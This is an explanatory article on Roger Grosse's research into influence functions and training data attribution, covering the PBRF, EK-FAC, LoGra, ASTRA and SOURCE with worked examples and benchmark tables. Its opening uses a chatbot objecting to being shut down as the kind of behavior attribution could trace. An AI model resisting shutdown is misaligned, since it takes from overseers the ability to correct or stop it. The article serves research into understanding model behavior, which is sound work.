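# Roger Grosse's influence-function research: tracing model behavior to training data

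## What an influence function estimates in a neural network

Training data attribution (TDA) estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of a trained model. For example, if a chatbot objects to being shut down, an investigator may want to know which training documents made that answer likely. Roger Grosse, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, also works on this problem as a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to *Roger Grosse*, his profile on the site of MATS, a research fellowship where he is a mentor. In the abstract for his Stanford Electrical Engineering talk *Challenges in Scalable Training Data Attribution*, he asked how to "trace surprising behaviors of machine learning models back to their training data". His main tool is the influence function, a first-order estimate of how a model's parameters or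 outputs would change if one training example's weight changed slightly. The one-line formula is half a century old, but researchers took longer to work out what it means for a neural network.

### The classical formula

The loss L(z, θ) measures how poorly a model with parameters θ performs on a training example z. Training lowers the average loss J(θ) over all N examples. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and how steeply it rises. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of J, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.

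The direct way to measure what an example contributed is leave-one-out retraining: train again without the example and see what changes. Doing this for every example takes as many training runs as there are examples. The influence function replaces those runs with a derivative. Give the example z some extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε = −1/N removes the example, and ε = 1/N adds a second copy. Write θ*(ε) for the parameters that minimize this sum, and θ* for the original optimum at ε = 0. The gradient vanishes at a minimum, so for every small ε

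∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives H · (dθ*/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0. Solving for the derivative and multiplying by ε yields the classical formula:

θ*(ε) − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The gradient gives the direction in which the training example pulled the parameters. The inverse Hessian increases that pull in directions where the average loss is flat, since moving the parameters there raises the loss only a little, and reduces it in directions where the loss rises steeply.

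A list of parameter changes is hard to interpret, so one usually asks about a query: the prompt and completion, or the test example, whose behavior one wants to explain. Let f(θ) be some measurement on the query, such as the log-probability of the completion. The chain rule then gives

f(θ*(ε)) − f(θ*) ≈ −ε ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

With this choice of f, an example has positive influence if adding it would make the completion more likely. The product of H⁻¹ and ∇f, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP), is the same for every training example, so one can compute it once per query and then take its dot product with each training gradient. The IHVP still requires a lot of computation, and for large models Grosse's group uses a compact approximation called EK-FAC.

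Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in robust statistics in 1974 to study how sensitive an estimate is to single observations. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) defines them by shifting a small share ε of the probability onto one data point and differentiating the estimate with respect to ε. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

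Suppose we fit a single number θ to the data 1, 2 and 6, using the loss ½(θ − t)² for each data point t. The optimum is the mean, 3, and the Hessian of the average loss is 1. Removing the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/3. The gradient of the loss on 6 at the optimum is 3 − 6 = −3, so the predicted change in θ is −(−1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1. The formula therefore predicts a new optimum of 2, but retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

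The estimated change of −1 has the right sign but is a third smaller than the true change of −1.5. The formula divides by the curvature of the full dataset, which is 1, but removing the 6 also removes its share of the curvature and leaves 2/3. Dividing by 2/3 instead gives the exact change. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) makes the same correction in its leave-one-out relation, which uses the Hessian without the removed example. The error is large here because there are only three data points; for the mean of a thousand, it would be a tenth of a percent.

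The small example fails only because removing a third of the data is a large change. It satisfies both assumptions behind the derivation, that the training loss has a unique optimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally satisfy neither. They often have more parameters than training examples, and therefore many optima, and people stop training them early to save computing time or avoid overfitting. The Hessian can then have zero eigenvalues, which mean it has no inverse, or negative ones, which mean the parameters are not at a minimum.

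### The mismatch with retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence estimates in image classifiers of increasing size. For a given test image, they picked the 40 training images with the highest influence scores, removed each in turn, retrained, and correlated the predicted effects with the measured ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the Pearson correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.95 in a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.24 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the small network's correlation fell to 0.41. The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, were better but less orderly, with correlations above 0.6 for most of the architectures.

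Perhaps the most instructive test by Basu and colleagues used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images. The correlations for two test images were below 0.15. As a control, they removed nothing and trained for two more epochs (passes through the data) on all the images. The loss on one of the two test images dropped by 0.679. A change that large can easily obscure the effect of removing one training image, and they suspected that the retraining results themselves were unreliable. They still concluded that influence estimates in deep networks are fragile and often wrong.

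### Five sources of the discrepancy

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) analyzed the mismatch in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, a paper on which Grosse is the senior author. They started from full retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the number that influence code computes. Each change accounts for part of the mismatch. We can apply the same steps to the three-number example if we suppose that training stops at 2.5, short of the optimum at 3.

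The *warm-start gap* comes from where retraining begins. Cold-start retraining starts from the initial random parameters, while warm-start retraining continues from the trained ones. The influence function is a derivative taken at the trained parameters, so it can only describe parameters near them. If there is one optimum, both methods reach it, and in the example both give 1.5. In a network with many optima, the starting point affects which one gradient descent finds.

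The *proximity gap* comes from damping. To make the Hessian invertible, practitioners add a positive number λ to each of its eigenvalues. This is mathematically the same as adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the training objective, where θˢ stands for the trained parameters. The damped formula therefore approximates retraining with a penalty for moving away from θˢ. With λ = 1, warm-start retraining without the 6 stops at 2.1 instead of reaching 1.5.

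The *non-convergence gap* comes from stopping early. When training resumes from an unfinished model, the parameters move even if nobody removes anything. In the example they drift from 2.5 toward 3, or to 2.75 with the leash on. That drift says nothing about the 6. Bae and colleagues regard it as a nuisance, and they designed a new objective to cancel it. Its minimizer is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In the sign convention of Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, it is

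PBRF(ε) = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where h(θ, xᵢ) is the model's output on the i-th training input. The middle term is the familiar reweighting of the example z, and the last is the proximity penalty. The first term replaces the training loss. It penalizes any change in the model's predictions on the training data, and it measures that change with a Bregman divergence:

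Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ)·(y − yˢ).

This is the loss at the new output y minus the value predicted by the tangent line at the old output yˢ. Subtracting the line removes the slope of the loss at the old output, which would have driven further training. The remainder is zero at the old output and, as long as the loss is convex in the output, never negative. The trained parameters are therefore optimal for the new objective, however early training stopped.

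For squared error the divergence reduces to ½(θ − 2.5)², and the data points 1, 2 and 6 drop out of it. With nothing removed, the minimum of the whole objective sits at exactly 2.5, so the drift is gone. With the 6 removed and λ = 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

(θ − 2.5) − ⅓(θ − 6) + (θ − 2.5) = 0,

and hence θ = 1.8. The ordinary training loss under the same penalty gave 2.1, and the difference of 0.3 is the pull of unfinished training.

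*Linearization error* is the error from following a tangent instead of solving this problem in full. The influence estimate for the PBRF is −ε (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ). Here G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation to H that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs. This substitution matters in practice. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found an eigenvalue of about −5 in the plain Hessian of a ResNet, where the usual damping of around 0.0001 was too small to offset it. In the example, G is 1 and the gradient is 2.5 − 6 = −3.5, so the estimated change is about −0.58, which gives an estimate of about 1.92, against the true PBRF of 1.8.

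*Solver error*, finally, arises because nobody can invert such a matrix exactly for a real network. For a single number it is zero.

Bae and colleagues measured all five parts on models ranging from logistic regression to a small Transformer. They trained each base model, chose 20 training examples at random, and deleted them one at a time. For each deletion, they retrained under every objective in the sequence and measured how much the resulting models' outputs differed on the training data. To reduce chance differences, the cold-start runs reused the original initialization and, for the length of the original training, the original batch order. The table compares two of their networks with the worked example.

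| Step | Result in the example | Size of the step, ResNet-20 on MNIST | Size of the step, two-layer Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | 1.5 | – | – |
| Start from the trained parameters (warm-start gap) | 1.5 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Add the proximity penalty (proximity gap) | 2.1 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Replace the loss with the Bregman term (non-convergence gap) | 1.8 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Linearize (linearization error) | 1.92 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
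| Solve approximately (solver error) | 1.92 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, which meets the classical assumptions, every entry rounds to zero. For the neural networks, nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the three gaps. Bae and colleagues call them gaps because each is a difference between the answers to two different questions. Only linearization and the solver introduce errors in answering the question at hand. In the Transformer, these errors are small next to the gaps but thousands of times larger than in the ResNet. That comparison is loose, since the two models' outputs differ in kind, but the larger errors are notable because the Transformer is the model in the study most similar to those Grosse's group later examined.

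In all five networks, the test-loss effects predicted by influence functions correlated much more strongly with the PBRF than with retraining. For a multilayer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers) on MNIST, the Pearson correlation was −0.55 with cold-start retraining, 0.22 with warm-start retraining and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. For the other three networks, correlations with retraining ranged from −0.28 to 0.51, and those with the PBRF were all above 0.9.

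In an appendix, Bae and colleagues report −0.10 instead of −0.55 for what appears to be the same comparison, so little should be concluded from the minus sign. Agreement with the PBRF is also weaker when measured only by the order of the examples. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the Pearson correlation was 0.93 but the rank correlation was only 0.52. A few deletions with large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the rest are ranked almost at random. This is a problem for someone who wants a full ranking, but may not be for someone who wants only the handful of most influential examples.

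### Is the PBRF the right target?

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions are not inherently fragile and accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed. An obvious objection is that they changed the target step by step until the influence formula was its derivative, and then reported that the formula matches the target. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes damped Gauss-Newton influence as exact for the PBRF rather than an approximation to something else. On that reading, a correlation of 0.98 shows that deleting one example is a small enough change for a linear approximation to work and that the solver is accurate. This is useful to know, but it is not evidence that the PBRF describes what training on different data would do.

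The objection is valid but limited, and Grosse and colleagues conceded its main point in 2023. They tested their large-scale method against the PBRF and wrote that they did not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately cared about. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) still evaluates its estimates against the PBRF and explicitly not against retraining. This is a sensible way to compare solvers, since the PBRF is well defined and far less noisy than retraining.

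A less noticed experiment in the 2022 paper is a better answer to the objection than the headline correlations. Bae and colleagues continued training from the same parameters twice, once with the full dataset and once without the example, and took the difference between the two results. This also cancels the drift, but it uses the ordinary training loss and does not depend on the Bregman construction. Agreement with influence estimates rose from 0.21 under plain warm-start retraining to 0.73 on MNIST, and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. On two small regression datasets it reached 0.52 and 0.92. So a good part of the apparent failure was drift, and influence functions do track something about actual training, at least for a limited stretch from the model's current parameters.

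Noise probably accounts for another part. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), again including Grosse, argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Two training runs on identical data already give different models, and removing one example from a large dataset shifts the range of likely outcomes so little that the change is visible only over many runs. Bae and colleagues made this problem worse by deleting random examples, most of which presumably matter little to any given test image. Basu and colleagues had deleted high-scoring examples, and when they tried examples from the 30th percentile of scores in their small network, agreement with retraining fell considerably. A near-zero correlation on random deletions is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it looks.

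In reply, Bae and colleagues stress that many practical uses of influence functions do not need exact retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a subset of MNIST and ranked every example by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% by PBRF score contained over 80% of the mislabeled examples, and influence functions did similarly well. They compared these rankings only with random inspection, a weak baseline because mislabeled examples tend to stand out in other ways too, such as by having high loss. Still, the result supports the claim that finding influential or mislabeled examples requires a usable ranking, not a prediction of what retraining would produce.

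Other uses do require an accurate prediction about retraining. One is repairing a model by deleting the offending examples and training it again. Schioppa and colleagues analyzed this case and concluded that influence functions predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and become less accurate as training goes on. The researchers could correct wrong predictions with a few gradient steps on influential examples, which is consistent with influence functions describing changes close to the trained parameters. Jackknife-style uncertainty estimates, which refit a model with one observation left out at a time and measure the spread, also need the refits to be right. So does any method that values data by the difference it made to the finished model. Bae and colleagues list data poisoning among the uses the PBRF can serve, but that is doubtful when the attacker plants examples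 in advance and depends on the victim's whole training run going wrong.

Most of these uses also involve many examples at once, and Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data. The most demanding use is to claim that a model would behave differently if its developer had left certain documents out of the training data. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss cases where training reorganizes a network's internal representations or assembles complex circuits, so a document that mattered because it set off such a change could receive a low score.

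## Computing influence in large language models

Two parts of the influence formula take a lot of computation. One is the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP), which involves a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. The other is computing a gradient for every training sequence under consideration, each as large as the model. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest models anyone had studied this way before 2023 were vision transformers with 300 million parameters. Their study covered four language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters.

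Grosse and his collaborators first fit an approximation Ĝ to the Gauss-Newton Hessian, once per model. For each query, they use Ĝ to compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP), a step they call preconditioning the query gradient, and compare the result with the gradient of each candidate training sequence. With a good choice of Ĝ, preconditioning takes little compute, and nearly all the remaining compute is spent on the training gradients.

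### Approximating the curvature

Koh and Liang had computed the IHVP with an iterative algorithm called LiSSA. To find (G + λI)⁻¹v for a gradient v, it starts from r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) rⱼ₋₁,

where G̃ is an estimate of G from a small batch of data and α is a step size. If α is small enough, α rⱼ approaches the answer. The algorithm never writes out G, only its product with a vector, but each such product costs at least as much as a gradient. LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, and it has to start again for every query.

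James Martens and Grosse had introduced an alternative in 2015, as a way to speed up training. Their Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) replaces G with a matrix that is easy to invert. Take a layer with inputs a, and let s be the gradient with respect to its outputs. The weight that connects input i to output j then has gradient aᵢsⱼ. The whole weight gradient is the Kronecker product a ⊗ s, which multiplies every entry of a by every entry of s. The layer's block of G is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ over the data, and K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

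G ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ssᵀ].

This treats the activations as independent of the gradients. K-FAC also ignores any curvature that links different layers. In return, the inverse of A ⊗ S is just A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so one inverts two small matrices instead of one enormous one. (To estimate S, one samples the "correct" next tokens from the model's own predictions, since the real ones would give a different matrix.)

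The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, with a = s = 2 on half the data and a = s = 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s², both of which are 2, and gets 4.

EK-FAC, which George and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S but refits the eigenvalues, setting each one to the average squared size of the gradient in its eigenvector's direction. This gives the correct 8 in the example, though in a larger layer the eigenvectors may be inaccurate. Damping is simple because the eigenvalues are already known. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue.

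A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full block of G has 1.6 × 10¹³ entries. EK-FAC stores 1 million numbers for the eigenvectors of A, 16 million for those of S, and 4 million eigenvalues. The total of 21 million is about five times the number of weights in the layer, but about a millionth of the number of entries in the full block.

Estimating curvature is harder for language models because the gradient for a sequence is a sum over its tokens. The curvature for 512 tokens would be 512 times that for one token if the tokens' contributions were independent, and 512² times if they were identical. The correct factor probably varies by direction, since grammar may be nearly independent from token to token while topic persists through a passage. Grosse and colleagues therefore fitted A and S as if the tokens were independent, then fitted the eigenvalues to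 the exact summed gradients. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they also split A and S into two blocks each to save memory.

In a talk later that year, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) recalled that the group had first thought of EK-FAC as "a kind of naive baseline" that was too fast to be accurate.

### Searching the training data

Computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, or millions of dollars, and a naive search would repeat the computation for every query. The group tried two ways to cut the cost.

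They began with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They kept the 10,000 top-scoring sequences for each query and computed influence only for those. A filter based on shared words removes sequences related to the query only in meaning, which the group most wanted to find. It also makes queries harder to compare, since two queries may have different influential sequences only because the filter kept different ones. In his talk, Grosse called the approach "unworkable".

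Grosse and colleagues' second method was to batch the queries. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so they could compute it once and compare it with many preconditioned query gradients held in memory. Only a few query gradients fit in memory at full size, so they stored each layer's query gradient as a rank-32 matrix, the product of two thin matrices. For the 1,000-by-4,000 layer, this takes 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The compression changed the influence scores very little and let them run about 50 queries at a time.

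Batching avoids the bias toward shared words, but it still leaves most of the corpus unsearched. The group estimated that, for most queries, they would need to scan about 5 million unfiltered sequences to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten, so they scanned at least 10 million, or roughly 5 billion tokens. That makes the search about as good as the filter at finding sequences with high influence scores. It may still miss the most influential sequences in the corpus, so failing to find a close precedent for an answer is weak evidence that none exists.

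The study also measured influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers and embeddings as fixed. It covered only pretraining, although many of the queries came from conversations with a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The scores can therefore help explain how a pretrained model became able to give a response, but not why the fine-tuned assistant preferred that response to another.

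### Checking the approximation

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the PBRF, the retraining-like target that influence functions approximate. They used small networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and two regression datasets. For each of ten test examples per dataset, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples and correlated the estimates with the PBRF. They did the same for LiSSA and for a plain dot product between gradients, which ignores curvature.

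EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, and both beat the dot product on every task. The same was true for five queries on an 810-million-parameter language model, though the group could only approximate the PBRF there. EK-FAC was at least ten times faster than LiSSA, even counting the initial fit, and its advantage grows with the number of queries.

EK-FAC and the dot product gave clearly different search results. One query for the 810-million-parameter model paired the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". In a search of 100,000 sequences, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 contained key terms from the query, compared with 10 of the dot product's. Shared words are a crude measure of relevance, and the group had rejected them as a filter, but the dot product's top result, a passage about accident records and salvage titles for used cars, had no apparent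 connection to the query.

### Testing against retraining

Agreement with the PBRF does not show how well the scores predict actual retraining. Later work mostly tests this with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers draw perhaps 100 random subsets, each containing half the training data, train several models on each subset, and average the models' results on the query. The attribution method predicts the result for a subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and measured results across the subsets, usually averaged over many queries.

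Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, prefer the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to leave-one-out retraining because the effect of removing a large group of examples is easier to distinguish from noise. However, the LDS assumes that the effects of examples add up, and one greatly inflated score can spoil a method's predictions. It also requires many training runs. Wang and colleagues trained 5,000 networks for their MNIST test and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, 1,000 times. Doing the same with a 52-billion-parameter model would be impractical.

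Their paper, with Grosse as its last author, also introduces a method called ASTRA, which improves on EK-FAC by iteration. It repeats

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α (Ĝ + λI)⁻¹ [(G̃ + λI) xₖ − ∇f],

where ∇f is the query gradient and Ĝ is the EK-FAC approximation. The bracket measures how far the current x is from solving the equation. Starting from zero with α = 1, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it using the real curvature. A few hundred steps were enough: 200 in most experiments and 300 for GPT-2.

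ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when the researchers averaged scores over several separately trained models. The largest gain was for ResNet-9, an image classifier, where ASTRA with averaging reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Some of that gain may come from the averaging. EK-FAC also requires two extra assumptions for the convolutional layers in image models, so the improvement may not carry over to language models.

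The same experiments suggest why LiSSA has often done badly in published comparisons. Stopping it after J steps is roughly equivalent to adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With α = 0.1 and 100 steps, the extra damping is 0.1, about twenty times the value Wang and colleagues chose for MNIST. Heavy damping suppresses the directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and removing those directions on MNIST and FashionMNIST substantially lowered the LDS.

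### Compressing the training gradients

ASTRA does not reduce the computation needed for the training gradients. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), which Grosse co-wrote, proposed computing these gradients once, shrinking them and storing them on disk. Multiplying a gradient by a projection matrix would shrink it, but for a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,000 projected dimensions, that matrix would take up 128 terabytes. The paper's method, LoGra, instead uses the structure behind K-FAC. Since a layer's gradient is a sum of products a ⊗ s, LoGra projects a and s separately and multiplies the shorter vectors. This reduces the projection matrices to about 1 gigabyte and avoids the need to form the full gradient.

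Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, using one A100 GPU.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per batch | 4 | 256 |
| Query–training pairs scored per second | 12.2 | 79,004 |
| GPU memory while scoring | 75 GB | 15 GB |
| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |

They estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours to score 256 queries against the whole dataset. At the rates in the table, LoGra needs under two GPU-hours, plus about 60 beforehand to compute and store the gradients. LoGra therefore uses roughly 200 times fewer GPU-hours for the first 256 queries, and the 6,500-fold reduction that the paper reports applies only to each later batch. EK-FAC would also have done better in the comparison with the 2023 study's rank-32 batches of 50 queries.

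Grosse and colleagues had doubted that such projections would work. Multiplying by the inverse curvature stretches the flat directions until most directions matter about equally, and then no small set of them can stand in for the rest. Choe and colleagues reply that damping changes this. If σᵢ is the curvature in direction i, they show that the direction contributes to the influence score with weight

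σᵢ / (σᵢ + λ).

Without damping, every direction has a weight of 1, which is what Grosse and colleagues feared. With damping, a direction has a weight of 0.99 if its curvature is 100 times the damping term λ, and 0.01 if its curvature is a hundredth of λ. Damping already discards most of the flat directions, so a projection that drops them should lose little.

In retraining tests on two small image classifiers and GPT-2, LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC and clearly above the other methods, so the doubt was too pessimistic. The theory only partly explains this success, because keeping the high-curvature directions beat a random projection on the image tasks but not on GPT-2, and Choe and colleagues used random projections for their large models. Wang and colleagues' finding that flat directions matter is also a reason for caution, although their experiment used very light damping, which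 gives those directions more weight.

For the billion-parameter models, the only evidence is that the results look sensible. When Llama3 described a product for manipulating dreams, LoGra's top match was a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. But for Pythia-1.4B, a smaller and weaker model, several top matches had no visible connection to the output.

### What current software can run

In *GraSS*, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the many near-zero entries in gradients to speed up compression further, by up to 165% on billion-parameter models. Open-source libraries now package most of these methods. In *DATTRI-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran K-FAC and EK-FAC with projected gradients on Qwen models of up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs. On average, their library was 3.2 times as fast as the best competitor. Each of these runs scored only 512 training sequences,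 so they show that the computation fits in memory, but not that it is practical for searching a full training corpus. Liu, Zhou and colleagues checked scores against retraining only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Bergson, a library from the research group EleutherAI, can store gradients for reuse or score sequences as it reads them. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) timed gradient collection on models of up to 12 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to compare methods by LDS. EK-FAC scored 0.257, and TrackStar, an influence method that compresses gradients, scored 0.184. Two methods that use information from the training run did better. SOURCE scored 0.387, and MAGIC, which differentiates through every training step, scored 0.983. MAGIC's score is too high for noise in the retraining to explain EK-FAC's low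 score.

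## Following an example's effect through a training run

An influence function uses only the final parameters, so it cannot account for when the model saw an example. It also leaves out the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) and assumes that training reached an optimum. If a developer pretrains a model on one dataset and fine-tunes it on another, using an influence function requires pooling the two datasets and assuming that the final parameters are optimal for both. That assumption is often false, because fine-tuning can erase some of what the model learned earlier. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) add in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that data can help form an ability and then become redundant, so the final checkpoint no longer shows that the data mattered.

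### Differentiating through every step

Unrolled differentiation computes an example's effect by differentiating through the whole training run. Suppose we again have the data points 1, 2 and 6 and the loss ½(θ − t)², but now train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters on a small batch of data at each step. We start at θ = 0 and use one data point per step, with a learning rate η of 0.5, so each step moves θ halfway toward the current data point. In the order 1, 2, 6, θ goes to 0.5, then 1.25, then 3.625. In the order 6, 1, 2, it goes to 3, then 2, and stays at 2 on the last step.

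We now multiply the 6's update by 1 + ε, where ε is a relative weight, so removing the 6 means setting ε = −1 rather than −1/N. This changes θ by −εηg, where g is the gradient on the 6 at that step. Every later step multiplies the change by 1 − ησ, where σ is the curvature of the loss. In this example σ is 1, so each later step halves the change.

| Order of the data | Final θ | Effect of removing the 6 (retraining) | Unrolled estimate | Influence function at the final θ |
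|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 3.625 | −2.375 | −2.375 | −0.79 |
| 6, 1, 2 | 2 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.33 |

Unrolling is exact here because the curvature is constant and each data point appears only once. The influence function gets the comparison backwards. When the 6 comes first, later steps pull θ away from it, so the gradient on the 6 is large at the end of training and the formula gives a large effect.

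In a network, the multiplier 1 − ησ becomes a matrix, I − ηH, with a different Hessian H at every step. The standard calculation works backward from the end of training and needs the parameters at each step. Storing them for a 10,000-step run of a model with 120 million parameters, at four bytes each, would take 4.8 terabytes. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) reports that the largest model anyone had fully unrolled had 300,000 parameters. For larger models, researchers had unrolled only the last epoch, which does not measure the effect of data from earlier in training.

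One can also work forward, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues do, updating the effect alongside the parameters. This avoids storing the training steps, but it requires a separate vector, as large as the model, for each example or group whose removal is being studied.

### Deriving SOURCE

Bae and Grosse's method, SOURCE (Segmented Stationary Unrolling for Counterfactual Estimation), divides the thousands of steps in a training run into a few segments. It estimates an example's average effect over random choices of batches, since the effect in any single run may be noisy. Within each segment, SOURCE treats the average gradient ḡ and average Hessian H̄ as constant, uses the mean learning rate η, and assumes that gradients and Hessians at different steps are independent.

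Consider one direction with curvature σ and a segment of K steps. If an earlier segment has already shifted the parameters in that direction, each step multiplies the shift by 1 − ησ. The share that survives the whole segment is

(1 − ησ)ᴷ ≈ exp(−ηKσ).

The example also has an effect within the segment. A batch of B examples includes it B/N times on average, and the update divides by B, so its average push per step is ηḡ/N. A push with j steps left in the segment shrinks by (1 − ησ)ʲ. Adding up the pushes gives ḡ/N times a geometric series:

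η [1 + (1 − ησ) + … + (1 − ησ)ᴷ⁻¹] ≈ (1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ.

The table works this out for η = 0.1 and K = 100.

| Curvature σ | Contribution factor in SOURCE | Plain inverse, 1/σ | Damped inverse, 1/(σ + 0.1) | Share surviving a later segment of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 | 90% |

In the steep direction, 100 steps are enough for the parameters to settle, so the contribution matches the plain inverse, but the next segment removes almost all of it. In the flattest direction, the parameters have moved only a small part of the way to their optimum, so the contribution is less than a tenth of what the plain inverse gives. Most of that contribution remains after the next segment. Examples from early in training therefore affect the final model mainly through flat directions.

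The damped column uses λ = 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here. It stays within a factor of 1.3 of the SOURCE column at every curvature, so SOURCE with a single segment nearly reproduces damped influence functions. Practitioners usually set λ by hand, but the derivation shows that a shorter run or a lower learning rate needs more damping. The remaining difference is that SOURCE averages the gradient and curvature over the segment, while an influence function takes both from the final parameters.

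With several segments, an example's contribution in each one shrinks in all the later ones. The predicted effect of removing it is

θ(−1) − θ(0) ≈ (1/N) Σ over ℓ of S_L ⋯ S_(ℓ+1) r_ℓ,

where L is the number of segments, S_ℓ = exp(−ηKH̄) and r_ℓ = (I − exp(−ηKH̄)) H̄⁻¹ ḡ, each with the values for segment ℓ. A dot product with the query gradient turns this into a score. For an example that appears only in the first of two training stages, the sum reduces to S₂r₁/N₁, where N₁ is the size of the first dataset.

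Computing the matrix exponentials directly would be impractical, but one can apply the two functions to the eigenvalues that EK-FAC, the compact curvature approximation, already supplies. EK-FAC is less convenient for models trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update separately. Bae and colleagues compute the exponentials for those models from a cruder approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian.

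SOURCE needs curvature estimates and training gradients at every saved checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much computation as influence functions. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment first, which reduces the computation to three times as much for three segments. Both versions also require a record of the learning rates and the number of steps, which outsiders often lack.

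### How well SOURCE predicts retraining

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image classification, text classification and language modeling. The models ranged from 560,000 parameters to GPT-2 with 120 million, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They generally used six checkpoints in three equal segments. They measured accuracy by LDS, the retraining test on random subsets, using 100 subsets and retraining 5 to 100 times on each.

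With a single trained model, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. Their results for FashionMNIST, the clothing images, include both versions:

| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, scores averaged over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

TracIn also uses saved checkpoints, but it only adds up dot products between training and query gradients and ignores curvature. SOURCE takes six times the computation of influence functions on a single model, but with one model it did about as well as influence functions averaged over ten. The extra computation is worthwhile because averaging also requires training all ten models.

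When the group averaged scores over ten models, SOURCE led on every task except CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. EK-FAC may be the cause, since the CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-9, the convolutional architecture on which ASTRA, a correction by Wang and colleagues, improved on EK-FAC most. ASTRA also works inside SOURCE.

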